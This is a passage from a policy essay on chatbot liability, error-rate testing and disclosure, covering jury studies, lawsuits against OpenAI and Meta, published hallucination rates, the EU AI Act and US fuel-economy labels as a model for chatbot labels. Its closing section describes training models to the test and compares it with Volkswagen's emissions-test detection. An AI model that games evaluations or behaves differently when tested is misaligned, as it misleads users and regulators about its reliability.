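OpenAI relies on a similar distinction in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. A test showing that ChatGPT sometimes encourages violent users would not contradict this argument, but it might show that the general risk was foreseeable.

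### How mock jurors treated a company's risk analysis

Some of the largest US verdicts against carmakers followed evidence that the company had calculated a risk and decided not to pay to reduce it. In one case, a Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages against General Motors after a man burned to death in his truck. Jurors repeatedly told an interviewer that the company "knew". An appeals court later overturned the verdict.

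In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for doing such calculations. He gave each of 489 people eligible for jury service one version of a written case about a carmaker that had not changed an electrical system, although the change would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per car. In every version, courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed its designs. Participants received standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages and how much.

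Viscusi (2002) then ran a follow-up experiment with 206 people to test whether the presentation of the analysis mattered. His later article, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), reports the results of both experiments.

| What the carmaker did | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis, though it thought there might be some risk | 85% | $1 million |
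| Weighed costs against lives, valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Did the same, using the regulator's value of $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer did an analysis, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: the company explained how such analyses had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The carmaker that followed the regulator's method therefore faced a median award ten times that of the carmaker that did no analysis. Viscusi suggests that participants treated the $3 million figure as an anchor and felt they had to exceed it to make the company take safety more seriously. If so, the result depends partly on the number they read.

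Even when the company had avoided the analysis, 85% of participants awarded punitive damages, though the amounts were lower. The good explanation in the follow-up brought the median award back to $1 million, so a company that can show its analyses save lives may lose little by doing them.

Viscusi's experiments did not include a company that measured the risk without putting a price on life, or one that measured it and then fixed the problem, so they are weaker evidence about measuring error rates than they might seem. A table of wrong drug doses is less offensive than a memo in which a company decides that the victims are not worth the cost. The manager's email would be the closest chatbot equivalent of that memo if she had compared the price of the fix with the likely cost of settling claims.

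The participants also answered a questionnaire alone, without hearing witnesses or lawyers. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* summarises related experiments in which deliberation made awards larger and more variable, so deliberating might not have made the participants more moderate. However, *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, a review of research on jury behaviour, concludes that juries usually evaluate conflicting evidence reasonably. Judges can also reduce excessive awards. In the Ford Pinto case, which made this kind of analysis notorious, the judge cut punitive damages from $125 million to $3.5 million.

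Viscusi believes that such verdicts taught carmakers to stop studying safety systematically. When General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, its 315-page internal investigation mentioned no safety study of the switch. The company had also told staff to avoid the word "defect". This doesn't prove that lawsuits made General Motors vague, and the vagueness did not protect it from penalties. The company paid a $35 million fine for failing to report the faulty switches, which had caused at least thirteen deaths.

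### Wagner's argument that liability rewards ignorance

The law professor Wendy Wagner made a broader argument about chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). To win a lawsuit, someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a product has to present scientific research showing that the product can cause it. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do this research, but any danger it finds becomes evidence for the victim, who often has no case if the manufacturer does none. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce.

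Thorough testing doesn't reliably protect a manufacturer from liability. Some states excuse a company that missed a danger despite doing state-of-the-art research, while others do not. Even where this defence exists, a company can lose it if its research falls slightly short of the standard, and the claimant can still use any bad results as evidence.

Wagner cites a comparison by the National Research Council, a US scientific body. The Council could at least partly assess the health hazards of more than 90% of pesticides and drugs, which regulators require companies to test, but only about 10% of largely unregulated chemicals. So companies seldom study long-term toxicity unless they have to. The comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to liability, because the research is also expensive and brings in few sales.

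Her argument applies less well to most chatbot errors, because she limits it to harms that appear long after exposure and have many possible causes. A user who took a wrong dose usually has the conversation and can show what the chatbot answered and what happened next. Outsiders can also measure error rates, as Oumi did for Google's AI Overviews, so a developer's decision not to test doesn't keep the rate unknown. The argument is stronger for gradual harms, such as psychological dependence on a chatbot. It is also somewhat stronger once a developer withdraws a model, because outsiders can no longer test it and the developer's records may be the only ones.

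### The legal risks of not testing

American courts also impose a duty to test. In a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must keep up with scientific knowledge and test their products. Wagner cites a lawyer's list of ways to breach this duty, including running almost no tests, checking too small a sample, and testing under conditions unlike real use. A developer that tested its chatbot only on trivia and then promoted it for health questions could be accused of the last of these. Wagner objects that the duty has little force when victims can't prove causation without the missing tests, but that is a smaller obstacle for someone who has the chatbot's wrong answer in writing.

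Avoiding knowledge on purpose is riskier still. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a person can be reckless without recognising a danger if they know facts that would make it obvious to others and could have reduced it with little effort or expense. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that never thought of testing answers about drug doses would not meet this definition, but one that cancelled the test because the first 50 answers looked bad might. An email explaining the cancellation could be worse evidence against the developer than the finished test.

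A developer might also worry that fixing an error would amount to admitting it. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence largely removes this problem. If the developer corrects the dose errors or replaces its general warning with a specific one after the user's injury in June, the user can't use the change to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The user can still use it for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by the developer that a fix was impossible.

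The rule doesn't cover changes made before the injury, so a fix in May would be admissible. Federal appeals courts have mostly held that it doesn't cover tests or investigations after an accident either, so a court might exclude the new warning but admit the error rate that prompted it. California's version doesn't apply to strict liability claims, which several people suing OpenAI in that state have brought.

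Test records can also be the developer's best evidence of care. Air Canada offered no such evidence, while OpenAI's helped it to beat Walters.

### Meta's internal chatbot tests

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta is the clearest recent example of internal AI tests reaching a court. The state sued in December 2023, accusing Meta of endangering children and misleading the public about it. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* describes documents from discovery in which safety staff repeatedly raised concerns about the company's AI companions.

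The state's expert witness, the computer scientist Damon McCoy, also cited Meta's own tests, in which its chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports that at least some of the tests were of a product Meta had not released. Safety advocates want companies to find serious problems before release, so a developer could be alarmed to see the results of such testing used against Meta.

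In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million. After a separate trial before a judge, a further $567 million for remedying the harm to young people brought the total to $942 million. The case was mainly about social media, so the verdict doesn't show how much the chatbot tests contributed. Those tests also measured breaches of content rules rather than factual errors.

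The state argued that Meta's public assurances to parents about teenagers' safety conflicted with research it had kept secret, according to the legal news service MLex. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of their claims resemble those against Meta. If these cases reach discovery, the states will presumably ask for OpenAI's test results too.

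### Measuring less and publishing less

A developer that fears the results of a test can skip it, or run it and keep the results private. These choices have different causes and affect users differently.

A developer has the strongest reason to measure less when a problem would be expensive to fix. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an untested chatbot's wrong doses will cost the developer $5 million in claims. A test costs $0.3 million. If it reveals a problem that the developer can fix for $1 million, and claims then fall to $1 million, the total is $2.3 million, so testing pays. If the fix costs $8 million, the developer will probably leave the problem alone. It then faces the same $5 million in claims, the cost of the test and, say, a 20% chance of $10 million in punitive damages, for an expected total of $7.3 million. A developer that expects an expensive fix is therefore better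 off not testing, unless a court is likely to punish it for failing to test. Users lose most in this case, because nobody at the company learns about the danger.

A developer that keeps its test results private can still use them to improve the product. Secrecy also gives it some legal protection. In a US federal court, a claimant must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible before discovery begins, which is harder without a published error rate. Many cases also settle before any internal document becomes public. But if a case goes to trial, a private result proves knowledge as well as a published one, and the developer can't argue that it warned anyone. Its position is worse if it has also made reassuring statements, as New Mexico said Meta had.

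If a developer's internal tests reveal errors, a general warning is more consistent with the results than a reassurance. The statement that a system "can make mistakes" is still true if an internal report found that 20% of its doses were wrong, although a jury might well consider it misleading. The law of evidence may therefore encourage developers to combine detailed internal testing with vague public notices. It is harder to establish whether developers also test less for legal reasons, because a claimant's lawyers can't find results from tests that were never run.

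## What the evidence shows about disclosures and their readers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish some error rates, and OpenAI has continued to do so while fighting lawsuits over ChatGPT's answers. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that the law punishes precise statements about reliability and so developers keep error rates out of every public document. A narrower version, that the law keeps useful figures away from ordinary users, could still be true, depending on what the published rates measure.

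### What the published error rates measure

The figures closest to everyday use came from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a model it released in December 2025. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, OpenAI tested the model on thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and another AI model with web access graded the responses. About 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a response can contain many claims. If each has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven or eight claims has about a 6% chance of containing an error. Someone deciding whether to trust a response needs the 5.8% figure, though an advertiser would prefer to quote 0.8%.

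The same comparison showed that GPT-5.1 Thinking had made major errors in 8.8% of responses, up from 7.3% for the model it replaced. A company that expected every published error rate to be used in a lawsuit would be unlikely to have volunteered this result.

By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting a different test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra made any factual error in ChatGPT conversations where users of earlier models had flagged one, and how often it repeated the flagged error. OpenAI warns that it chose especially error-prone cases, so the results shouldn't be read as the error rate in normal use. The test is good for comparing models, but users can't learn from it how often Astra's answers are wrong. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the GPT-6.1 Terra model, the only section on hallucinations covers the same test.

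Fear of liability could explain why OpenAI moved away from an estimate of everyday errors, but the reason could also be technical. Once models make few errors on typical prompts, researchers need harder prompts to tell the models apart. OpenAI gives this reason for replacing some of the safety tests in the same card.

OpenAI also put a hallucination rate in its launch announcement for Astra, then changed it twice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found a rate of 4.2% in the early afternoon of 3 September, 2% by 5:20 p.m. and 4.2% again the next day. The rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel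 and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the test and omits the number of questions.

If the results vary by a few points, 2% and 4.2% may not be meaningfully different, and neither is precise enough to print beside a chat box, which is a reason for caution apart from any legal risk. The episode also suggests that OpenAI did not regard the figure as a serious legal danger, because a company worried about misstatement claims would presumably not halve its stated error rate and then double it again within about a day. According to the announcement's small print, the scores were the maximum at any effort setting, so users on other settings may get worse results.

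Anthropic's figures also show that an error rate depends on how one counts the questions a model declines to answer. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on one multilingual test the model answered 12.1% of the questions wrong and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. It attempted the other 44.8% and got about 27% of those wrong. Anthropic could truthfully publish either 12% or 27% as the error rate.

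In its November 2025 model card, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on the fact-checked version of the trivia set that Oumi used. The model had to answer from memory. AI Overviews written by Gemini 3 can draw on search results, and Oumi measured their accuracy at 91%, so readers can learn little from the card's figure about the product most people see.

Of these figures, only the GPT-5.2 rates come close to estimating what a typical user will experience, and none breaks errors down by subject, such as medicine or tax. Ordinary users still see only a general warning, and the question is how much the law contributes to that.

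### Evidence on the causes of vagueness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall occurred because the researchers raised the bar for several indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

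The index is only indirect evidence about reliability statements. Most indicators concern topics such as training data, computing power and usage, and none measures whether a company gives ordinary users an error rate. Wan and colleagues found much the same pattern in disclosures about testing as in the system cards. Companies usually publish results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model may have memorised the answers.

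Wan and colleagues concluded that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than "systemic pressures" for or against it. IBM, xAI and Midjourney are all American companies under broadly the same law, yet their scores differ by as much as 81 points. This suggests that the law leaves companies a lot of choice. The law could still affect the scores, because a pressure that lowered every company's score by 20 points would not change the differences between them.

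Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than those that sell to consumers, and took the top three places. Business customers can lose more money, can afford lawyers and may have written the seller's claims into their contracts. If fear of lawsuits were the main reason for vagueness, companies that sell to businesses should disclose less. More likely, business customers ask for the information and reward sellers who provide it.

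Medical disclaimers are another place to look for the law's influence, since a cautious lawyer would want one in every answer about health. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested whether chatbots' answers contain them. The researchers took 500 medical questions that people commonly search for, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they asked 17 models released since 2022 each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

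| Year of the models | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 average. But in 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and the other two models gave them in about 2% of answers. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about medicines (2.5%) and emergencies (4.8%), where a mistake could do the most harm.

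Sharma and colleagues also tested questions about medical images and reported that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, included a disclaimer for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. That would make a simple average of the four models about 10%.

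Two limits of the study affect what it can show about developers' motives. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a statement that the chatbot isn't one. They also used the models through a programming interface, which doesn't display the chat window's permanent notice. Developers may have decided that this notice made a disclaimer in each answer unnecessary.

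Even so, the decline is hard to explain as a response to legal risk. Lawsuits over chatbots became more common in these years, yet developers let an easy form of legal protection almost disappear. Sharma and colleagues could not determine which design changes caused the decline, but they suggest that developers may have prioritized fluent conversation and user engagement. OpenAI's tests are consistent with a dislike of unnecessary caution, since the Astra card lists fewer "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" as an improvement. In this case, commercial reasons seem to have outweighed legal ones.

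Commercial and technical reasons could also explain the missing error rates. OpenAI's rate of major errors went from 7.3% to 8.8% to 5.8% over three models released within months of each other, so a notice would need frequent updating. A single rate would also hide differences between subjects. And a company that competes on benchmark scores has little to gain from reminding users of its models' failures.

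The notices of DeepSeek and Mistral, which are based outside the United States, are no more informative than OpenAI's. This is only weak evidence against American litigation being the main cause of vagueness, because both companies also have American users and can copy American wording.

### Litigation risk and company reports

Annual reports allow a better comparison, because the companies all want to impress investors but face very different risks of being sued. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard studied the lists of business risks in US companies' annual reports. Before the SEC made these lists compulsory in 2005, companies could largely choose what to include, although the safe harbour for forecasts gave them a reason to write meaningful warnings.

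When disclosing risks was voluntary, companies at higher risk of being sued listed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than companies at lower risk. After disclosure became compulsory, the lower-risk companies improved and the difference narrowed. If the threat of lawsuits generally made companies vague, the companies most likely to be sued should have written the least informative lists. They may have listed more risks because their businesses were riskier, but that doesn't explain why their lists were easier to read.

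Richard Cazier, Kenneth Merkley and John Treu (2020) found that optimistic language about the future, which the safe harbour can protect, carried less risk of investor lawsuits than optimistic language about the present. This is less encouraging for AI developers, because their error rates describe the present.

Some evidence also suggests that courts tolerate vagueness. Cazier, Jeff McMullin and Treu (2021) found that courts and SEC staff were less likely to criticise risk disclosures as inadequate when the disclosures were longer and contained more standard wording. A company could conclude that it should keep adding boilerplate. The two findings can both be true, since a company might write clearly because it fears being sued and also write at length because length seems to reduce criticism.

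These studies suggest that whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies vague depends on what the law rewards. The companies Nelson and Pritchard studied could gain legal protection by warning investors properly. AI developers have no comparable rule for their error rates, so a greater risk of lawsuits might not affect them the same way.

The disclosures also differ in kind, because a list of risks for investors describes what might go wrong but seldom how likely it is. Even a clear and detailed list is closer to OpenAI's help page on types of error than to a measured error rate. Investors also have analysts to read the lists for them, while a chatbot user has only a few seconds to read a line of small print. The research therefore supports the idea that liability can encourage developers to describe specific dangers, but it provides little evidence on whether they would publish numbers.

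### What users gain from a general warning

The importance of vague disclosures depends on whether better information would change what users do. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs of guidance about finance, medicine or AI. Each paragraph had a disclaimer in ordinary type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top, or had none. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the paragraph, how likely it was to be correct and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Across 378 sets of ratings, placement had no statistically significant effect on the disclaimer's reported influence, and trust averaged 3.94.

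These results are weak evidence. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 on average even when the paragraph had no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when it had one. A missing disclaimer can't influence anyone, so the question evidently measured something else. Todkar also reports a "transparency paradox", in which a disclaimer makes an AI system seem honest and therefore more trustworthy, but this finding comes from participants' written comments rather than the ratings. The sample was small and mostly highly educated, and the study did not test whether participants caught errors.

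In a randomised trial by Yavuz Selim Kıyak and colleagues (2026), medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and some of them saw its standard warning that it can make mistakes. The warning made no difference to how they took its advice. The students may already have known that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the survey by Kelley and colleagues suggests that most other people know this too.

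Blanchard and colleagues, who describe this trial in a review of 18 studies of how people use AI answers, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Another experiment they cite tested a warning about AI as a source. The warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims, so people can apparently accept that a chatbot makes mistakes without doubting the answer they are reading.

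The review also suggests that researchers know little about why warnings fail. Almost every study measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured whether they became suspicious or tried to check its answers. A warning might fail because people don't notice it, because they notice it but don't bother to check, or because they check and miss the error. Each problem would need a different remedy. None of the 18 studies compared topics, so none tested whether users check a medical answer more carefully than a travel tip.

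### What users gain from more specific information

A warning helps most if it makes people doubt the wrong answers and not the right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and ten are wrong. If a general warning makes a user reject 20 answers at random, the user will, on average, avoid two errors and lose 18 good answers. If the developer can say that eight of the ten errors are among the 20 answers about court cases, a user who rejects those 20 will avoid eight errors and lose only 12 good answers.

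Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) compared a general warning with information about individual answers. They gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic questions from the US law school admission test and on estimating quantities in pictures. One group saw a permanent disclaimer, another saw the words the model was least certain about highlighted, and a third received advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, all three methods made people less likely to follow wrong advice in at least some of the tests, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision about whether to rely on the model.

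More precise information may not always help. Highlighting uncertain words is much more specific than a disclaimer, but it seems to have had much the same effect, making people more cautious overall. One possible reason is that a word can be uncertain without being important. For example, a model may assign similar probabilities to two synonyms but a high probability to a wrong date.

Expressing uncertainty in plain language has helped people judge AI answers more accurately. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people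 overestimate how accurate language models are, and that they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflects the model's actual confidence. Such wording helps only if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

Ángel Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that comes closest to a test of informative disclosure. They gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail at spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Participants who read the descriptions caught more of the system's errors and relied on it more when it was right. The systems were much simpler than a chatbot, whose failures are harder to summarise in a sentence, but this is the best evidence that a warning about a specific weakness is worth giving.

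There is less evidence about the effect of publishing an overall error rate. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (2019) told people how accurate a prediction model was and then let them use it. The stated accuracy affected how much people trusted the model, but the effect depended on the accuracy they then observed. Chatbot users often can't see whether an answer was right, so a published figure might influence them for longer. Whether that helped or harmed them would depend on how well the figure applied to the questions they asked.

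Even a suitable figure may not predict how well people do with the system. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the condition and decide what care to seek. Language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using whatever resources they normally would. Some of the drop came from the conversation between person and model, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, but a developer that advertised 94.9% accuracy for a similar product would still mislead patients about their own chances of identifying a condition.

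These experiments matter for the law because some defences assume that people who have read a general warning will check the answers. The judges in Hamm doubted that consumers do this, and Kıyak's trial supports their doubt.

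## Rules that require or standardise reliability figures

If developers avoid publishing error rates because a court might find the figure wrong, a legislature can require every developer to publish one and specify the test behind it. The developer then doesn't have to choose and defend a test, and it can't escape the risk by staying vague. The European Union will require figures for some AI systems but has not settled how to measure them. The United States has required both a figure and a test for new cars since the 1970s.

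### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used for listed purposes such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They also include AI in some products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

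The European Commission's official text of *Article 13* requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions for use. These must give the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that "can be expected", the metrics used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change the result. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. This is very close to an informative disclosure, but it is riskier to write than a past test result because the provider has to state what accuracy the deployer can expect.

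However, the Act does not name a metric. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a minimum, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The choice of metric can matter a lot. If 50 out of 1,000 job applicants are suitable, a screening tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate but finds no suitable applicants.

The technical standards meant to fill this gap are late. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, published by Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists the European standard on accuracy as still under development. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, identifies the Act's broad scope as a central difficulty, because the same provisions must work for very different techniques and uses.

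The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were late. The duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company selling a hiring tool today therefore has no duty under these articles to tell employers how often the tool is wrong, and may never have one for the current version.

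### What the EU duties leave out

Most general chatbots are not high-risk, because their developers do not intend them for any of the listed purposes. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the developer's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A developer whose instructions rule out use in hiring and diagnosis, and whose advertising does not contradict them, has a good argument that the accuracy duties don't apply.

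If a bank turns a general chatbot into a credit-scoring tool, the bank becomes the provider and has to produce the accuracy figures. Article 25 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the original developer to help with information and documents, unless the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The developer can therefore avoid this duty with a disclaimer that gives no information about reliability.

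The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025 under the amended *Article 113*. Developers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators, which for the most capable models includes evaluation results. An airline that builds on a model might learn that it invents facts, but the Act doesn't require the developer to say how often. Ordinary users get only what the developer chooses to publish.

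### How US fuel-economy labels work

The fuel-economy label on every new car in the United States is a better model for a chatbot disclosure, because the same agency controls the test and the wording. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the system in *In re Ford Motor Company F-150 and Ranger Truck Fuel Economy* (2023). The manufacturer drives the car at about 80 miles per hour on a flat road, puts it in neutral and measures how quickly it slows down. This "coastdown" test shows how much drag and friction the car must overcome. The manufacturer then runs the car on rollers that reproduce those forces and calculates how much fuel it uses.

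The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes the test procedure, including the formulas. It repeats about 15–20% of the manufacturers' tests itself, and it adopts a figure as its own once it is satisfied with it.

The current rule, set out in eCFR's *Fuel Economy Labeling*, requires the label to show city, highway and combined miles per gallon (mpg), the mpg range for similar vehicles and the annual fuel cost. The label must also include the sentence "Actual results will vary for many reasons", followed by examples such as driving conditions. The buyer therefore sees this general warning alongside three specific mpg figures.

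Congress also limited how buyers can use the figure in court. Under 49 USC 32908, a fuel-economy disclosure on the label "does not establish a warranty" under federal or state law. Without that rule, a figure such as "47 mpg" would closely resemble an express warranty.

Gaetano Paduano tested this protection after he bought a Honda Civic Hybrid with a label promising 47 mpg in the city and 48 on the highway. He got between 23 and 30. In *Paduano v. American Honda Motor Company, Inc* (2009), the California Court of Appeal rejected his warranty claims but let him pursue Honda for deceptive advertising. *Hybrid Auto Fuel Efficiency Ad Claims Could Be Deceptive* (Zale, 2009) explains that Honda's brochure suggested he could match the EPA estimates while driving the hybrid like a conventional car. An employee of a Honda dealer had told him that he would need a special driving style, which could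 be dangerous in traffic. The law protected Honda's use of the required figure but not the claims Honda added to it.

### Hyundai, Kia and the limits of the protection

Manufacturers can still face serious penalties for a false figure. In 2012 the EPA ran its own coastdown tests on cars from many manufacturers and found that Hyundais and Kias had more drag than the companies had reported. According to the EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), the companies had tested at temperatures that helped their cars coast further, prepared the tyres for the best results, and chosen favourable runs instead of averaging across runs. In some cases they relied mostly on runs with a tailwind.

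The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia* puts the overstatement at one to six miles per gallon. The companies corrected the figures, reimbursed owners for the extra fuel, paid a $100 million penalty and gave up emission credits worth more than $200 million. The penalty was formally for understating greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on the same test. Buyers also sued under state consumer law. K&L Gates' *Ninth Circuit U-Turns And Approves Nationwide Class Settlement In Automobile Class Action* (2019) reports that an appeals court upheld a settlement worth about $210 million.

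Ford's customers did much worse when they alleged that Ford had cheated on its coastdown tests and that the true combined figure for its F-150 truck was 20 mpg instead of 22. The Sixth Circuit held in 2023 that federal law overrode all their state-law claims, including fraud, because the EPA had adopted the figures as its own. The Justice Department and the EPA had already closed their investigations without taking action, so no court decided whether Ford had cheated. The same court later allowed lawsuits against General Motors over "clean diesel" advertising, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Preemption Ruling Adds Uncertainty For Car Cos*.

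A chatbot law could adopt the warranty rule without producing this result. An honest developer needs protection from claims that its chatbot does worse for some users than it did in the official test, but not from claims that it rigged the test. Letting buyers bring rigging claims helps enforce the law when a regulator lacks money or interest.

### A standard error test for chatbots

A regulator designing a chatbot label would first have to choose the tasks. Drug doses, tax and document summaries could have separate figures, as city and highway driving do on fuel economy labels. The test questions should be a random sample of what people ask about each subject, with personal details removed, because Google's main objection to Oumi's test was that its questions were unrepresentative. The test should also use the default version of the product, which would rule out OpenAI's launch figures for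 Astra because they were the best scores at any effort setting.

The regulator would then have to define a serious error. One possible definition is an answer that would probably injure someone who followed it, cost them more than $500 or make them miss a legal deadline. Two experts could grade each answer without knowing whose chatbot wrote it, and a third could settle disagreements. The results need to list refusals separately, because a developer could otherwise lower its error rate by making the chatbot decline hard questions.

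With invented results for 1,000 answers per subject, the label might look like this:

| Subject | Serious errors | Figure on the label (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 30 | 3.0% (2.0% to 4.3%) |
| Tax | 60 | 6.0% (4.6% to 7.7%) |
| Document summaries | 10 | 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%) |
| Unit conversions | 0 | Below 0.3% |

The range in brackets is a confidence interval. It accounts for chance in which questions the testers drew, but not for bad grading or unrepresentative questions.

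The last row shows why a perfect score doesn't justify printing "0%". If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in 1,000 independent answers is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the test can't rule out error rates below about 3 in 1,000. A claim of 1 in 100,000, like the one Pieces made, is 300 times stronger than this evidence supports. A chatbot that made a serious error in one answer per 1,000 would be 100 times worse than claimed, but would still have a 37% chance of making no errors in the test.

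The answers must also be independent. A tester could get 1,000 answers by asking 100 questions ten times each, but a chatbot that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again. If the correlation between repeated answers is 0.5, the 1,000 answers contain about as much information as 180 independent ones. After a perfect score, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.6% instead of 0.3%.

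Developers will want an AI to do the first round of grading, which is reasonable if experts also check a random sample of the answers it passes. Suppose the AI flags 50 of 10,000 answers and the experts confirm 20 serious errors. They then check a random 1,000 of the remaining 9,950 and find none. As many as 0.3% of the unflagged answers, or about 30, could still be seriously wrong, so the 10,000 answers contain between 20 and about 50 serious errors.

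Each figure should state the model version and the test date, and it should expire when the developer changes the model. Retesting with 1,000 new answers would detect a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6% about 90% of the time, but it would usually miss a rise from 3% to 4%. Detecting the smaller rise 80% of the time would take about 5,300 answers from each version. If two graders each spend ten minutes on every answer and cost $100 an hour, grading costs about $33,000 for 1,000 answers and about $177,000 for 5,300. A large developer can easily afford this for a handful of subjects, though perhaps not for every minor update, and a start-up might need an exemption or a cheaper test.

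Requiring the test as well as the disclosure also avoids the drop in testing that Polinsky and Shavell predicted.

### Training to the test

Once a test determines what appears on the label, developers will try to do well on it. They could train a model on the test questions, or on very similar ones, without making it more reliable elsewhere. Volkswagen went further by programming diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their emissions only while it lasted.

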